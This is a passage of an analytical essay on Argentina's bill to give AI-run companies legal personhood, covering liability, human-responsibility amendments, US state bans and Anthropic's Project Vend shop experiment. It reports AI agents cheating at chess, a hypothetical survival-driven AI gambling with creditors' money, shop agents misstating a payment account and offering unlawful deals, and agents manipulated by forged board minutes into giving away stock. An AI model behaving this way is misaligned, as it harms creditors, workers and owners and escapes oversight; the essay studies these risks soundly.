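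Milei answered on 18 June in an official statement, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026). He mainly argues that personhood ties a set of assets to an activity, so people know what they can claim if something goes wrong. He says this matters more if AI-run firms are riskier than others. He would rather have a company's assets to claim against "than no protection at all".

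But without a company, victims could usually sue whoever was using the AI. Suppose a woman runs delivery drones through an automated company that owns $10,000, and the drones cause injuries worth $1 million. The victims can recover 1 per cent of that from the company. If she had run the drones in her own name and a court held her liable, they could also have claimed her house and savings. Milei's argument works for an AI system that nobody owns or operates, but for any other system, limited liability can leave victims with less.

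Salomon's suppliers faced the same problem, so Milei can fairly say that it isn't peculiar to AI. He also writes, correctly, that humans exploit loopholes too and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after Enron, the American energy firm that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. But an American court sent Enron's former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, to prison. In 2002 Congress also made managers more answerable by requiring chief executives to certify their companies' accounts personally, with up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying false ones. Milei promises that AI-run firms would face the same penalties as other companies, but a firm without human managers would have no manager to send to prison.

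He also finds a contradiction in Harari's argument that prison cannot deter an AI system although bankruptcy would be like death to it. If bankruptcy is that bad, Milei replies, AI-run firms should be more careful than human executives. This is plausible for a healthy company, which has a lot to lose, but a failing one has an incentive to take risks. Suppose an automated company has $100,000 and must repay $150,000 next month. It will certainly fail if it does nothing, but a bet with a one-in-five chance of doubling its money could save it, and its creditors bear most of the loss if the bet fails. An AI system that put survival first would take the bet. Human directors are tempted to do this too, which is one reason the law can punish them for it.

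### Wealth and concentration

Milei begins his economic argument with the history of the limited liability company, which he wrote in June "unleashed capitalism's full potential" after 1602 and led to the Industrial Revolution. In his reply to Harari, he adds that the Industrial Revolution multiplied global output about two-hundredfold. Limited liability can't explain much of how that growth began, because British businesses had no general right to it until 1855, when Britain was already industrial. A study by Argentina's main industrial association and the consultancy Accenture, which El Cronista reports, found that AI could raise the country's labour productivity by 1.2 percentage points a year. Existing companies can use AI too, so the possible gain is a reason to adopt AI but not, by itself, to create companies without people.

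Milei argues that AI makes it easier to start a business, so firms should become smaller and more numerous. He worries more about states, because only they have a monopoly of power. But the number of companies is a poor measure of how concentrated power is. One person could own a thousand automated companies, and ten thousand independent ones might all rely on one developer's model.

Sturzenegger was more cautious about the results. "Will this work? We don't know," he told the senators, but he thought it was worth trying because it might lead to developments nobody had imagined. He saw no reason to think AI would be "inherently less secure". The models that cheated at chess are a reason to think it would be, though they don't show that an AI director would cheat more often than a human one.

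The Argentine company lawyer Daniel Vítolo makes a different argument, that legal personality is a way to regulate AI. A registered company has a name, an address and accounts, and a judge can freeze its money or order its dissolution. None of this is possible with an anonymous program that trades through borrowed accounts. This is the best argument for personhood, but it holds only if owners are required to register their programs. Owners with something to hide would prefer to stay anonymous, so the law would also have to penalise anyone who ran such a program outside a company.

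Vítolo's argument also weakens Harari's image of a master key. Legal personality is a bundle of powers, and legislators can grant some without the others. They could let an automated company own a warehouse and sue a supplier, but forbid it from funding politicians or owning other companies. Harari can reply that wealthy companies are good at getting such limits removed.

### The search for someone to answer

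The bill met objections over liability, state control, money laundering and jobs, as Muñoz (2026) reports in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*. On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, announced a change: automated companies would need a responsible person or legal entity, so that responsibility did not "come to nothing" in a disaster. Companies could still use AI to make decisions, under supervision.

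Bullrich described the new control as "physical, human", but she also said that the management body should include at least one legal entity competent to control automated systems. A legal entity can be another company, and if that company were also automated, one AI system would be responsible for another. To ensure human control, the final wording would have to require a human being somewhere in the chain of responsibility.

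In the latest reports, from the end of August, companies run by AI were still only a proposal. The government was still negotiating changes to the bill to win votes, according to *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* (Beraza, 2026). The full Senate was not going to take up the bill before the second week of September.

A separate bill in the lower house (Cámara de Diputados), *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, is much stricter. It also gives automated companies legal personality and limited liability, but each must have a human compliance officer who lives in Argentina. The officer answers for whether the system operates lawfully and for the company's obligations to tax authorities, workers and consumers. If the post stays empty for more than 30 days, the company loses limited liability for obligations that arose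 during the vacancy, and administrators and shareholders who tolerated the vacancy must pay those debts themselves.

The same bill requires larger or riskier automated companies to insure against harm their systems cause, which would help the victims of the $10,000 drone company. These companies must also keep records that let a court reconstruct important automated decisions.

Argentina's politicians were thus willing to let a machine decide, but they kept looking for someone else to answer for its decisions. As in Hobbes's example of the master whose servant hands over money, one party acts and another is responsible. But the master had ordered the payment, whereas a compliance officer may learn of a decision only after the AI system has carried it out, and may not understand it. He could become someone a company pays to take the blame. The role makes sense only if he can see what the system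 is doing and stop it.

### American states that deny AI personhood

Three American states have passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to artificial intelligence, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. In 2023 North Dakota excluded nearly the same list from its legal definition of a person. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, and also for bodies of water, plants, the weather and astronomical objects. These lists suggest that legislators were at least as worried about rivers with rights, like those in New Zealand that Harari mentions, as about AI.

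None of these laws abolishes the legal personality of corporations, and North Dakota's definition of a person includes organisations. A corporation remains a legal person even if its directors follow an AI system's advice on everything, but that doesn't make the AI system one. Utah had passed a law in 2023 recognising DAOs as legal entities. A state can therefore refuse personhood to AI and still let software run much of a legal person's business.

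The American law professor Shawn Bayern has described how a program might come to control a company with no human members. Someone sets up a limited liability company, which has more flexible rules than a corporation. Its operating agreement commits it to follow a program's decisions, and then its only member leaves. Bayern argues that in some states the company could survive without members, and the program would in effect control a legal person. Other lawyers doubt that courts would allow it. But a law that denies personhood to AI would not obviously prevent it, because the scheme does not depend on the program being a legal person. To stop it, legislators would have to change company law, for example by requiring every company to have a human manager.

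### An AI shopkeeper

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents, had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Claude chose the stock, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers by message, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. Claude had no legal personality, so everything it bought and sold belonged to someone else.

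The shop started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. Claude turned down $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. It let customers talk it into discounts and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase, which used newer models and better tools and added shops in New York and London. A second AI agent acted as chief executive. Weeks with losses became rare, although Anthropic gave much of the credit to the tools and procedures. The chief executive supervised poorly, approving customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Those models are now well behind the best ones, so the shop's losses are weak evidence of how much money an AI-run company could make today.

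The agents' legal mistakes are more relevant to Argentina's bill. They were ready to agree a fixed price for a future delivery of onions until someone pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. They also offered an employee work as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Neither mistake required any wish to cheat, so fear of punishment would not have prevented it. People noticed in time, and Anthropic would have been responsible for the shop if they had not. An automated company with $800 could have paid only a small fine.

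When The Wall Street Journal tried a similar machine in its newsroom, a reporter gave the agents forged board minutes suspending the chief executive's powers. The agents accepted the document and began giving away the machine's stock. Forged papers can fool a human director too, but he usually knows who the other directors are.
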